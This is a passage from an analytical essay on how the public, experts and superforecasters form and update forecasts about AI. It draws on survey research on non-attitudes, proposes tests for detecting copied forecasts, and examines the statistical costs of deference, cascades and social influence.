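| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| US public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The level that superforecasters most often considered likeliest rose from 7 in 2025 to 8 in 2026. Some individuals changed their answers by more than that. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, 74% of participants stayed within one point of their first answer, while 15% went up and 11% went down by more than a point. Since large increases and decreases occurred at similar rates, some of them are presumably noise.

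A control group is impossible because the institute can't shield a random half of the panel from the year's events, but it could measure the noise in people's answers by asking a few dozen of them the same question twice in one week. For now, the best comparison is between the groups, which all had the same nine months of news.

Over those months, the length of the software tasks that the best model could reliably complete more than tripled. But the public's average forecast hardly changed, and the gap between the public and superforecasters doubled from 0.32 to 0.64.

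The public may have seen less of the evidence, since most people don't follow measurements of software tasks. But LEAP's public group can't have missed all of it, because its members are unusually engaged and had answered several surveys about AI in the meantime, some of which included current figures. They also gave almost the same forecast as the other groups for how AI would do on those tasks by the end of 2026.

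The public may instead have seen the evidence and given it little weight, which could be reasonable. Someone who thinks AI's importance in 2040 will depend on hospitals, schools and regulators learns little from a benchmark. Someone who had expected all of this progress would also have no reason to change their forecast, which should already reflect it. This second reason doesn't fit the public well, because on most of LEAP's questions they had expected less progress than experts did, so the same events should have surprised the public more.

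The remaining possibility is that the public answered from habit. A person who thinks of AI as a bit more important than credit cards may say so every time, whatever happened in between. Each person should then have given nearly the same answer twice. If people were instead making up answers on the spot, many should have changed their answers a lot, with the increases and decreases cancelling out. An average change of 0.07 is consistent with both explanations, but a breakdown of individual changes by group would distinguish them. Showing a random half of the public a short list of the year's main AI events before the question would test whether they had missed the news.

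Seeing the experts' answers may also explain the superforecasters' larger change. The superforecasters started 0.36 below the experts and ended 0.17 below them. The institute published the first round of results in between, so the superforecasters could have learned that the experts rated AI higher and moved partway towards them.

The wider public's forecasts can shift faster than LEAP's small change suggests. In Anthropic's polls, the share of Americans who expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 rose by five points between August and September 2026. That September, OpenAI announced that one of its models had helped to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, another of the seven Millennium problems (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*). But plenty of other AI news came out that month, and we can't tell from two polls which news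 people had noticed.

### Going back to people who named a threshold

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 should have been a good test of evidence thresholds. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky as saying that people had named this challenge in advance more often than any other as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI, and that a week earlier forecasters had still expected a proof around 2035.

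A test, though, would require a list of the people who had named it, with their probabilities at the time and the probabilities they said they would move to. Yudkowsky relied instead on his knowledge of three decades of discussion. He is also a poor test case, because he already thinks advanced AI will very probably kill everyone, which leaves his probability little room to rise.

Existing forecasts of the milestone have a different weakness. On Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), the median prediction of 17 forecasters was that an AI would solve a Millennium problem in December 2035. The question requires the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the result. Alpöge worked with Claude on the Riemann proof, so a forecaster could consistently leave her date unchanged after seeing it.

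LEAP comes closer, because its 2025 question about the Millennium problems recorded dated forecasts from the public as well as from experts. The median expert gave 10% for 2027 and 60% for 2040, and the public's answers were similar. The Forecasting Research Institute also collected written reasons. Some people with low forecasts argued that AI would need "entirely new architectures" first, or that it could apply known techniques but not do creative mathematics. The institute could now ask those people whether they still think so. But the forecasters didn't say how a proof would change their forecasts about jobs, disasters or AGI.

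Mayland, the superforecaster who explained his answer to the same question, told the Forecasting Research Institute that there was a good chance of very powerful AI by 2040, which might make the problems solvable. If powerful AI makes proofs more likely, a proof in 2026 is evidence that powerful AI is closer. Mayland came close to saying this, but he gave no figure for how much closer.

Polls taken only after an event can't show whether it changed people's forecasts. On 21 November, the day after Alpöge's announcement, YouGov's daily poll, *Do you think AI will be able to solve math problems* (2026), asked about problems that the best human mathematicians can't solve. The answers can show what people thought that day, but we could tell whether the proof changed anyone's mind only if YouGov had asked the same people before.

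No published study seems to have recorded what evidence would change people's forecasts about AI, waited for the events to happen and then asked the same people again. The 22 participants in the 2023 adversarial collaboration would be good candidates for such a study, because they stated what they would believe if particular events happened before 2030. But they were all superforecasters or specialists, so a study of the general public would first have to collect such statements from its own participants.

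Such a study would first record the bookkeeper's present probability, her event and her probability if it happens. Suppose the event happens, and she then says 20%. A simple measure of how far she kept to her plan is

(new probability − old probability) / (promised probability − old probability)

For her this is (20 − 10) / (50 − 10) = 0.25, so she made a quarter of the move she had predicted. A result of 1 would mean she moved exactly as far as she had predicted, and 0 would mean she didn't move at all.

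One person's score proves little, because a recession might have explained the lost jobs, and staying near 10% would then be sensible. The researchers would therefore need to study many people with different events and compare them with people whose events didn't happen, who should have lowered their probabilities slightly. They should also ask a random subset of the sample for probabilities but no thresholds, because someone who has said "that would get me to 50%" may later say 50% just to be consistent.

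In the second interview, the interviewer should ask for a new probability before mentioning the event, then ask whether the person has heard about it. Those who haven't should be told the news and asked for a probability again. This distinguishes people who missed the evidence from people who saw it but didn't change their forecast. The interviewer should show people their old answers only at the end, so that they can't copy them but can still explain why their forecasts have or haven't changed.

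The study might need only about 470 people, a third of the size of LEAP's public group. Suppose noise alone gives the changes in people's answers a standard deviation of 20 points, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between people whose events happened and people whose events didn't. They would need 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (20 / 10)² people in each group by the usual formula, or about 63. Recruiting 470 people would be enough if one event in five happens within the year and a third of respondents drop out.

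They would also have to decide beforehand how to treat near misses. In a survey that ended on 10 June 2026, LEAP's median expert and median superforecaster each gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days later the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. This didn't count, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), because Anthropic had already released them. Someone who had said that a restriction on a first release would change her forecast might reasonably have changed it after the suspension too, but a study that looked only at the official outcome would record her as having done so for no reason.

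In the same survey, the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. When the institute asks the panel in December 2030 which kind of progress took place, it could ask for the catastrophe forecast again and see whether the people who answer "rapid" have moved to the number they gave for rapid progress in 2026.

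## How can one tell a person's own view from a repeated one?

Someone may raise her forecast from 2% to 10%, exactly as she said she would, even though neither number reflects her own view. She may have copied both from an expert, or made them up in 2026 just to finish the survey. Survey researchers have studied made-up answers since at least the 1940s, often with questions about politics, but they know much less about copied answers.

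### Answers with no belief behind them

The Survey Research Center asked the same American voters about the same policies in 1956, 1958 and 1960. The political scientist Philip Converse published an analysis of their answers in 1964. On a typical question, about 13 in 20 people took the same side in two successive interviews. If they had all answered by flipping a coin, about 10 in 20 would have done so.

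Smith (1981), in *Nonattitudes*, explains why Converse did not think these people had changed their minds. The averages hardly moved, so changes of opinion in one direction would have had to cancel out those in the other. Answers from 1956 also predicted the 1960 answers about as well as answers from 1958 did. If opinions had drifted, the 1956 answers should have predicted the 1960 answers less well.

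Converse proposed that some people had a fixed opinion and the rest answered at random. If a share s of people have a fixed opinion, the share who take the same side twice is

s + (1 − s) / 2

which equals 13/20 when s is 30%. The model fitted one question almost perfectly, about whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business. There, it implied that up to 80% of people had no real position. Critics such as Christopher Achen reanalysed the interviews and blamed the questions instead. In their view, most people had stable opinions, but vague wording made those opinions come out differently each time.

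George Bishop and colleagues at the University of Cincinnati found a more direct way to identify people who answer without having a view. In a study published in 1980, they asked people in the Cincinnati area about the Public Affairs Act of 1975, a law that never existed. The interviewers did not offer "don't know" as an answer, and 33% took a side. In one of the team's experiments, adding the option "haven't thought much about this issue" cut the share giving an opinion from 24% to 4%, according to HuffPost's *Beware*.

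Even these opinions had some basis. Smith describes a study of the Monetary Control Act, a real but obscure banking law, which many respondents seem to have supported because they guessed from its name that it would fight inflation. *Fictitious issues revisited* (Sturgis and Smith, 2010) found that people in Britain who called themselves interested in politics were more likely to give opinions on invented issues, while people who knew more about politics were less likely to. People who like to think they follow AI may be just as reluctant to admit that they have never considered a question.

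Zaller and Feldman (1992) offered another explanation for unstable answers in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*. They argued that most people have conflicting ideas about most issues and answer with an average of whatever comes to mind at the time. Recent thoughts come to mind more easily. In one Cold War experiment, 37% of Americans said they would allow communist reporters into the country, but 73% said so among those who had first answered a question about American reporters in Russia.

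Zaller and Feldman's own evidence came from a survey of 457 Americans in May 1987, with a second round of 360 in June. The questions were about guaranteed jobs, aid to black Americans and government services. A random half of the sample described their thoughts just before answering, and the other half just after. Among those who described their thoughts first, about three quarters showed some conflict on each issue. One teacher strongly favoured more government spending in May, saying schools were in crisis. In June, the same teacher wanted cuts, saying government was too big, and didn't mention schools.

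People have conflicting ideas about AI. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 69.5% of Americans agreed that using AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended outcomes, and 51.7% agreed that it would have valuable ones. These shares total 121%, so at least 21% agreed with both. If one of these people gives a 20% chance of an AI disaster after reading about a new drug and a 40% chance after reading about a hacked hospital, both numbers come from her own thinking, and she copied neither.

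Polls can be informative even when many respondents have no view of their own. *Is Public Opinion an Illusion?*, a reply to a book by Bishop, argues that well-designed questions reveal coherent collective preferences even on obscure issues. Averaging partly cancels out random answers but not copied ones, because thousands of people may have copied the same person.

### Eight tests

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) applies this research to people who rate AI systems' responses. It lists three signs of a non-attitude: a person's answer doesn't predict what she does, doesn't fit her related attitudes and doesn't last. A copied forecast may show none of them. A woman who heard on a podcast that she had a 30% chance of losing her job to AI may retrain because of it, accept the podcast's other forecasts and still say 30% a year later. She believes the number, so an interviewer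 needs different questions to find out whether she worked it out herself.

These are the answers an interviewer might expect from people with a view of their own, people who repeat somebody else's and people who make up a number on the spot:

| Test | Own view | Repeated view | Made-up answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask where the number came from | Describes observations or a calculation | Names a person, article or programme | Can't say, or says it felt about right |
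| Ask for reasons | Explains why the number isn't much higher or lower | Gives the source's reasons, or none | Thinks up reasons afterwards |
| Ask a related question that no public figure has answered | Works out an answer from the first one | Gets stuck, or guesses what the source would say | Gives another number with no link to the first |
| Check that linked answers fit together | They mostly fit, and she can repair a misfit | They fit where the source covered both | They fit only by luck |
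| Ask for an evidence threshold | Names an event and explains what it would show | Would move if the source moved | Names something vague or arbitrary |
| Ask again weeks later | A similar number, unless she has learned something | The same number, or the source's new one | Often a different number |
| Ask what others think | Can say how and why others differ | Expects many others to agree with the source | Repeats her own number, or says 50% |
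| Show an expert's number | Stays or moves partway, with a reason | Stays if she trusts her source more | Jumps to it |

Many people belong in more than one column, as Mayland did.

### Where the number came from, and why

Asking people for the source of their answer is easy, and they may reply honestly, as did the LEAP panelists who cited Hassabis's remark. But people often remember a claim and forget who made it. A person whose colleagues have been saying "2040" for years may sincerely believe that she worked out the date herself. Researchers would need a record of what each person had read and heard to find out how often people identify their sources correctly.

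The interviewer can also ask for an independent impression, which is what the person would believe from the evidence and arguments she knows if she set aside other people's conclusions. If she forecasts 30% but her independent impression is 10%, the difference comes from other people's conclusions. If she gives the same number for both, she may have her own view, or she may be unable to separate her own view from other people's.

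Zaller and Feldman studied how well people's reasons matched their answers on policy questions. They counted each person's remarks for and against a policy and compared the balance with the person's answer. The correlation averaged about 0.70 when people gave their reasons just after answering and about 0.40 when they gave them just before. Zaller and Feldman attribute much of the gap to errors in coding the answers, but some of it may come from people justifying what they had just said. An interviewer can avoid such justification by asking for reasons first, though thinking about reasons may change the probability a person gives.

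People can fail this test even when their views are their own. Zaller and Feldman report that psychologists have found that people sometimes remember an opinion they formed earlier but not what led them to it. For example, a nurse may have concluded that new hospital software always arrives late after seeing dozens of small failures she no longer remembers. In *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, Zaller later conceded that his best-known book had understated the force of opinions that people may be unable to put into words for a survey.

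An interviewer can just as easily mistake a repeated view for the person's own, because someone who has listened to a two-hour podcast can repeat the speaker's number along with all the speaker's reasons. The interviewer could ask how far the forecast would fall if one of those reasons turned out to be false. Someone who reasoned her way to the number should have some idea which reasons matter most, but someone repeating it may not, since the speaker may never have said.

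### A question without a famous answer

An interviewer can make it harder for people to repeat someone else's forecast by asking a question they are unlikely to have heard answered. Suppose a man says there is a 50% chance that AI will do most paid work better than people by 2035. The interviewer could ask how likely it is that his town's library will have no human staff on weekdays by then. He might say 5%, because AI could do the cataloguing but the council would still want someone at the desk. That explanation connects the two forecasts and is probably his own.

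A quick answer is weak evidence that someone holds a view of their own, since a third of Bishop's respondents gave an opinion on a law that didn't exist. The interviewer should therefore offer "I haven't thought about that" as an option. How often people choose such an option varies by country. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) reports a nine-country survey on military AI that let people answer "cannot assess". In China, 6.6% of respondents chose this for all six questions, compared with 28.5% in France. The Chinese respondents may have had firmer views or been less willing to say they had none.

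The man may also fail because he knows a lot about AI but nothing about libraries, so the new question should be about something familiar to him. Bishop's experiments support letting people say they have no opinion, since some would otherwise invent one. They didn't test whether a new question reveals who has copied an opinion.

### Other people's answers

HuffPost and the polling firm YouGov repeated Bishop's question online in 2013 with an "unsure" option, and only 15% gave an opinion. Other respondents read that President Obama wanted to repeal the law. Among them, 39% of Republicans and 3% of Democrats opposed repeal. When the question said instead that Republicans in Congress wanted repeal, 28% of Democrats and 4% of Republicans opposed it. The law is fictional, so nobody could have had an earlier view of it, and the names must have produced most of the split. The experiment is good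 evidence that people use public figures to form opinions on the spot, although many did so here by rejecting what the politician wanted.

To test whether a forecast is someone's own view, an interviewer can show them an expert's number and ask again. Someone who made up 30% may move most of the way to the expert's 70%. But a large move can also be sensible for someone who knows little about AI and trusts the expert, and the AI Impacts poll couldn't distinguish that trust from anchoring. Someone who is repeating one expert's forecast may also refuse to move towards another's, and so look like an independent thinker.

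Asking people what others think has a similar weakness. If a woman merely repeats what she takes to be the general opinion, her forecast will match her prediction of other people's answers, but it will also match if she has her own good reasons for an ordinary view. People may also sensibly treat their own view as a clue to what others believe, as Prelec's truth serum assumes. Prelec designed his methods to reward honesty and find correct answers, so their success at either doesn't show that they can detect copying.

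### Asking again

Researchers have studied asking a question twice far more than any other test here, and have found that people with real preferences often fail it. Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, mostly asked people to choose between two options, such as two imaginary candidates, and repeated the question moments later in the same survey. Across 53 of their surveys, an average of 23% of people changed their answer. In an earlier study with this design, none of the 9,472 respondents mentioned seeing a question twice.

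In another experiment, Jenke and King told people that candidate A had a three in four chance of being the better choice, then asked them to vote for four offices. A was the better bet every time, but 45% of people split their votes. Some may have been hedging. Jenke and King conclude that some randomness is part of how people make decisions, even when they know what they prefer.

Two different populations could produce a result in which 23% of people change their answer when asked a second time. In one, 54% of people never change their answer and 46% flip a coin each time. In the other, everyone has a stable preference but gives the opposite answer 13% of the time, since 2 × 0.13 × 0.87 is about 0.23. Asking a third time barely helps distinguish the two populations, because about two thirds of either would give the same answer all three times. After ten askings, 54% of the first population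 would have given the same answer every time, compared with about 25% of the second. Converse had only three interviews per person, which helps explain why his critics interpreted the same data differently.

People change their answers even to questions about their own money. *Same Person, Different Advice* (2026) describes an American survey that asked 3,712 people in 2007, and again in 2009, how much financial risk they were willing to take. The second time, 41% chose a different answer, but only 7.5% moved by more than one level on the four-level scale. The average hardly changed, although the financial crisis came between the interviews. An interviewer who took every changed forecast as a sign that the person had no view would wrongly dismiss many people who have one.

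When a person gives a different probability the second time, the size of the change matters, and so does where on the scale it happened. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (2024) cites research on people in which repeated probabilities varied more near 50% than near 0% or 100%, so a move from 50% to 60% means less than a move from 2% to 12%. Confidence and time to think also matter. In *Plinko* (2021), people who were more confident in their first beliefs tended to reproduce them more closely a few minutes later. The trade news site PPC Land reports that in one of Jenke and King's experiments, about 50% of people changed their answer when they had two seconds to respond, compared with 26% when they had six.

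A repeat interview can therefore help to identify made-up answers, but it is nearly useless for detecting copied ones. Remembering an expert's 30% is easier than working out a forecast again from scratch, so a copied number may be steadier than an original one. A repeat interview reveals copying only if the expert changes his mind between interviews and the respondent follows him.

### The Swedish survey as a test of consistency

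In Fors Connolly and colleagues' 2024 survey of 1,026 Swedes, 33.9% expected AI to lead to superintelligent machines beyond human control, but only 28.4% expected computers or robots that could do all types of jobs as well as people. These results seem inconsistent, because a machine far more intelligent than any human should be able to learn any human's job. Everyone who expected the first development should therefore have expected the second, so the second percentage should be at least as high as the first.

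The share of people who expected machines to be able to do every job (28.4%) was 5.5 percentage points lower than the share who expected machines too clever to control (33.9%). If the same people answered both questions, at least 5.5% of them, or about 52 people, expected machines that were too clever to control but couldn't do every job. The real share could be much higher. If the two answers were unrelated, it would be about 24% (33.9% × 71.6%). Fors Connolly and colleagues did not publish how many people gave each combination of answers, and nearly 90 people gave no usable answer on each question, so even the minimum is uncertain.

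The answers don't conflict if respondents took "all types of jobs" to include those of nurses, hairdressers and priests, which take a body and other people's acceptance as well as a capable mind. A person can believe that a machine will outthink every human and escape control but would still make a poor nurse, because it has no hands or because patients want a human being. AI researchers reacted to similar wording when they put the automation of all occupations 69 years after the automation of all tasks. Fors Connolly and colleagues suggest that the wording about jobs may have made their respondents more sceptical too.

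The survey also asked people when they expected each development. Adding up the answers gives these shares:

| Expected within | Machines that do every job | Uncontrollable superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 13.1% | 9.5% |
| 20 years | 22.9% | 23.2% |
| Any length of time | 28.4% | 33.9% |

For the next ten years, the answers are in the order we would expect from consistent people. Almost all of the mismatch comes from the answer "more than 20 years", which 10.8% chose for superintelligence and 5.4% for jobs. People may have thought less carefully about such a distant future, or they may think a few jobs will always need a human.

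The question about superintelligence may also have measured worry. Fors Connolly and colleagues used a statistical model to sort respondents into three groups by their answers. In the group where most people expected mass unemployment and serious damage to democracy, 65% also expected uncontrollable machines, compared with 11% in the most optimistic group. Some people may have answered according to how they felt about AI in general, much as others supported the Monetary Control Act because they disliked inflation. Some respondents may instead have repeated a familiar film plot without considering what else such a machine could do. Each question offered only "will" and "will not", so people with no view had to pick one or skip the question.

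An interviewer could ask people whose answers didn't match to name a job that the uncontrollable machine couldn't do. Someone who says "nurse" and explains why has a consistent view, while someone who is surprised by the question and changes an answer probably hadn't connected the two answers before.

Whether a person's answers are consistent is generally weak evidence of whether she has thought about them. *Surprisingly Rational* (2012) models people who follow the rules of probability apart from random noise, and finds that the noise can explain regular inconsistencies in their answers. A person who has thought about a question may therefore still give inconsistent answers. In experiments with members of the public and political elites, Coppock and Green (2022) found that changing one attitude need not change related ones, even in people whose views are consistent. Such people may have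 learned their views as a set, just as someone could take a whole set of consistent AI forecasts from one blog.

### What an evidence threshold adds

A person can remember "30%" as she would a phone number, without knowing what to expect if the forecast is right or wrong. To name an event that would raise her estimate to 60%, she needs some idea of both, because the event must be more likely if the forecast is right than if it is wrong, as the bookkeeper's example showed.

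Two parents might both give a 30% chance that AI will replace most maths teachers by 2035. One says she would go to 60% if a large school district halved its maths staff and exam results didn't fall. A record score on a maths test wouldn't change her forecast, because she thinks a teacher's main job is to keep thirty children working. The other says she would go higher "if AI got a lot smarter". The first parent has explained what she thinks teaching involves and why some evidence is irrelevant, so if she copied her forecast, she must have copied much of the reasoning too.

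But people can copy thresholds too. Many of those who named a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as a warning sign may have picked it up from each other. To find a person's own threshold, the interviewer can change the event slightly by asking what the person would think if AI had proved a less famous theorem, or had needed a mathematician's help. She can also ask for a threshold on the library question, since there is probably no common answer to copy.

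A sound view may also not depend on any single observation. Someone may give a low probability because of a base rate, or because of many clues that each matter little. The AI safety researchers and other specialists in the 2023 adversarial collaboration knew the subject well, but the median participant would have learned very little from the answer to even the best question. An interviewer who expected one dramatic event to change their minds might have wrongly concluded that they were repeating someone else's view.

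That project also showed that a threshold is hard to interpret when it depends on other people changing their minds, because the forecaster may be deferring to them or may trust their evidence. People used to discussing hypothetical cases will also do better at these tasks, whether or not the forecast is their own. Researchers have measured how informative thresholds are about future events, but there seems to be no research on how well thresholds reveal where a forecast came from.

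### Trying the tests on known copies

None of these studies checked which tests identify people known to have copied a forecast, and no other published study seems to have done so. The 2013 poll about the invented law came closest, because nobody could have held a view beforehand, but it included no follow-up questions about reasons or thresholds.

Researchers could check the eight tests on people whose forecasts have a known source. They would choose a subject that few people have thought about, such as the share of Norwegian ferries that will sail without a crew by 2035. One random group would spend an hour with data about ferries and make their own forecasts. A second would hear an expert's number, a third would hear the number and the expert's reasons, and a fourth would get none of these. Two weeks later, interviewers who didn't know who was in which group would give everyone all eight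 tests and guess where each forecast came from. Comparing the second and third groups would show how much harder it is to spot people who have copied the reasons as well as the number.

Even a good test would need careful use, because the share of flagged people who are actually copying depends on how common copying is. Suppose a test caught 80% of people who copied their forecasts and wrongly flagged 20% of those who didn't. If half of all people were copying, 80% of those flagged would be copying. If only 100 people in 1,000 were copying, the test would flag 80 of them and 180 of the other 900, so more than two thirds of those flagged would have a view of their own.

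## When is it reasonable to repeat someone else's forecast, and what does it cost?

It may be reasonable to copy an expert's forecast. Most people believe that the Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, although few of them have checked the evidence themselves. Copying a forecast about AI is riskier because the experts disagree. Copied forecasts also make surveys less informative.

### Two numbers for one person

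Suppose a pharmacist thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will check most prescriptions without a pharmacist by 2035. She bases this on how slowly her hospital adopts new software. Then she learns that several specialists put the chance at about 40%. She can't find a mistake in her own reasoning, but they know far more about AI, so she gives their figure the same weight as her own and settles on 25%. The 10% is her independent impression, and the 25% is her all-things-considered view.

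A person can honestly accept that the experts are probably right while her original view still seems right to her, because she doesn't yet see what is wrong with it. The philosophy paper *Six Roles for Inclination* describes people in this position.

Other people's arguments can also change an independent impression. If a specialist explains why hospitals will adopt this software faster than the last, and the explanation convinces her, her 10% might become 15%. The new number would still be an independent impression, because she would be relying on reasons she accepts rather than deferring to the specialist's conclusion. The line between accepting reasons and deferring is blurred, though. *Independent impression*, an encyclopedia entry that traces the term to a 2008 blog discussion, notes that Robin Hanson asked which side of the line a fact from an encyclopedia falls on.

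The pharmacist should use the 25% to decide whether to retrain. But if a researcher wants to average her answer with the specialists', she should give the 10%. Averaging her 25% with their 40% gives 32.5%, which gives the specialists' opinion three quarters of the weight instead of half.

### The case for borrowing

The pharmacist could spend months learning enough about machine learning to check one specialist's forecast, and AI is only one of many subjects on which she needs an opinion.

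Averages also have a mathematical advantage. If three specialists give an event chances of 20%, 40% and 90%, their average is 50%, which gets a Brier score of 0.25 whatever happens. The specialists' own scores average 0.34, again whatever happens (lower is better). The general rule is

squared error of the average = average squared error − spread

where the spread is the average squared distance of the forecasts from their own average. The spread is never negative, so the average forecast never scores worse than the forecasters do on average. Someone who is no more accurate than a typical member of the group should therefore expect to do at least as well by using the group's number. The specialist who said 90% will beat the average if the event happens, but nobody knows that beforehand.

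Superforecasters and AI systems also have better records than the public. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.081 on the Forecasting Research Institute's leaderboard in October 2025, compared with 0.101 for GPT-4.5. AI systems have improved since then, and *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* argues that they are now overtaking the best human forecasters. It mentions a founder whose system turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months. The pharmacist can now get a forecast from an AI system in seconds. But these records come from questions that resolve soon, so they are weaker evidence of accuracy on questions about AI in 2035.

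### Whom to trust, and for how long

In the 2023 adversarial collaboration, the median estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe was 20% in the concerned group and 0.12% among the sceptics. Someone who wants to defer to "the experts" has to choose one group or average the two medians and get about 10%, which would seem badly wrong to most people in both groups.

Choosing which expert to trust takes judgement about the subject, which non-experts lack. On the Millennium question, the LEAP panelists who trusted Demis Hassabis's optimism turned out to be closer to the truth than the one who trusted the Clay Institute president's doubts. But Hassabis runs an AI company, and the Clay Institute specialises in these problems, so a careful non-expert could easily have trusted its president instead.

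Fame is also a poor guide to whose forecast to repeat. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* criticises the influence of a post in which Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested that humanity was almost certain to die soon. The post contained few substantial arguments, and the critic doubted it would have had nearly as much effect if anyone else had written it.

Someone who borrows a forecast also can't tell from the number alone when to change it. Between April and November 2025, one of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario, moved his median date for AGI from 2031 to 2035. Anyone who had copied the first date would have been four years off his updated forecast by November unless they kept checking. The pharmacist can at least revise her own 10% if her hospital installs new software in a month.

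### What borrowing costs the group

The pharmacist's 25% may be a better forecast than her 10%, but it is less useful to someone who wants to combine the views of a thousand pharmacists. If all their errors have the same variance σ², and any two errors have a correlation of r, the variance of the average error is

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

Independent errors would give σ²/n, so n correlated answers are worth n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones, just as with forecasts on related questions. For people, the formula gives these figures:

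| People asked | r = 0.01 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 3.3 |

At r = 0.1, a thousand people are worth about ten, and the last 900 of them add less than one.

It takes little deference to produce that correlation. Suppose 1,000 people estimate a quantity with independent errors, and an expert's error is typically as large as theirs. If everyone moves a quarter of the way towards the expert, the correlation between any two people's errors becomes

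(1/4)² / ((1/4)² + (3/4)²) = 0.1

When everyone defers to the same expert, each person's typical error falls by about 21%, because a second opinion helps even if it is as fallible as their own. This gives each person a good reason to defer. But the typical error of the crowd's average becomes about eight times as large, because the expert's mistake is in every answer and doesn't cancel out.

This example generously assumes that the public's errors would otherwise cancel out. If most people expect too little from AI, moving their forecasts towards a better-informed expert's could improve the average too.

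### Double counting and cascades

People who hear the same forecast from several friends may not realise that it came from one source. Suppose two people start at even odds, find different evidence, and each reach 70%. Combining their evidence multiplies the odds by 7/3 twice, which gives 84%. If both got their 70% from the same podcast, the right figure is still 70%.

A commenter on *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* (2022) described a case from 2018. More than a dozen people had said that AI was about to reach a milestone, because smart people they trusted said so. The commenter asked a couple of those smart people, who had heard it from others and from Hassabis. The claim proved right about a year later, but a dozen people repeating it was hardly more evidence than Hassabis saying it once.

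In an information cascade, people answer in turn and sensibly ignore their own information. For example, a yes-or-no question might start at even odds, with each person hearing all the earlier answers and having a private hint that is right two times in three. If the first two people say "yes", the third should say "yes" even if her hint points to "no", because two hints outweigh one. The same is true for everyone after her. If the first two disagree, their answers cancel out and the third person is in the same position as the first.

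The first two people are both right with probability 4/9 and both wrong with probability 1/9, so one cascade in five settles on the wrong answer, however many people follow. If 101 people had answered privately, the majority would have been wrong less than one time in a thousand. In *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision Making*, Frey and van de Rijt study the effect of influence when people decide one after another. According to *A normative theory of luck*, people may also conform because they feel uncomfortable contradicting a crowd.

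Asking for probabilities can prevent the cascade in this example. After two people have said "yes", the third should say 89% if her hint agrees and 67% if it doesn't, so listeners can infer her hint from her number. But they can do this only if they know whose answers she had already heard, and in ordinary conversation they rarely do.

### When crowds see each other's answers

*How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) describes an experiment in which 144 students in Zurich answered six factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland registered in 2006 (the answer was 198). The students sat in separate cubicles, in groups of 12. They answered each question five times and earned money for good estimates. Between rounds, they saw the group's average on two of the questions, everybody's answers on another two, and no one else's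 answers on the rest.

When students saw other people's answers, their own answers became much more alike, but the group's collective error did not fall significantly. The truth ended up nearer the edge of the group's range of answers, while the students became more confident.

The students must still have become more accurate on average, as Becker (2018) points out in *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds*. By the rule for averages, if the spread of the answers falls and the error of their average stays the same, the average individual error must fall. For example, suppose the truth is 50 and two people say 30 and 60. After seeing each other's answers, they say 40 and 50. The average is 45 both times, but the individual answers are now closer to the truth on average. However, an outsider now sees a narrower range, with the truth at its edge.

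Becker also describes a larger experiment, first published in 2017, in which social influence improved the average itself. Its 1,360 participants, recruited online, estimated things like the number of sweets in a jar or the calories in a meal. Some answered three times without seeing anyone else's estimates. The others belonged to networks of 40 people and, between rounds, saw the average answer of their direct contacts. In half the networks everyone had the same number of contacts, and in the other half one randomly chosen person had far more than the rest.

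| Change from first to third answer | Equal networks | No contact |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of answers | −43% | −3% |
| Average individual error | −23% | −3% |
| Error of the group's average | −10% | no significant change |

The average improved because people with better first answers tended to change them less, and so pulled the others towards the truth. In the networks with one central person, the error of the average fell by 43% if that person's first answer pulled the group towards the truth, and rose by 19% if it pulled the group the other way. Becker argues that Lorenz and colleagues had too little data to detect an improvement like the one in the equal networks.

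Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people, including both of these, in *When social influence promotes the wisdom of crowds* (2020). Groups were more likely to improve after seeing each other's answers when a few of the first guesses were far too high. In the Zurich experiment, the average first guess for murders was 838, more than four times the true number, and moving towards other people's answers brings very high guesses down. When the first answers were closer to a bell curve, seeing other people's answers was more likely to make the group less accurate.

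Forecasts of the year AI will reach some milestone often include a few enormous numbers, so discussion may improve them more than it improves percentages, though none of these experiments tested forecasts about AI. Public debate about AI also looks more like the networks with a central person, because a few company heads and researchers reach millions of people. Whether their influence helps would then depend on whether their own forecasts are too high or too low.

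### Whom did forum users defer to?

The 2022 post on reporting timelines (forecasts of when AI will reach some advanced level) raised the suspicion that everyone was treating everyone else's forecasts as independent when they all came from about ten people. It ended by inviting readers to take a survey.

That October, 91 users of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, two websites where many people discuss the risks of AI, ranked the three people they deferred to most on timelines. The most common answers were themselves and Ajeya Cotra, each given at least twice as often as any other. Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky came next. The organisers also grouped Cotra, Christiano and Karnofsky together because they thought the three based their views on similar assumptions or arguments. People who named different members of that group may therefore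 have relied on much the same source.

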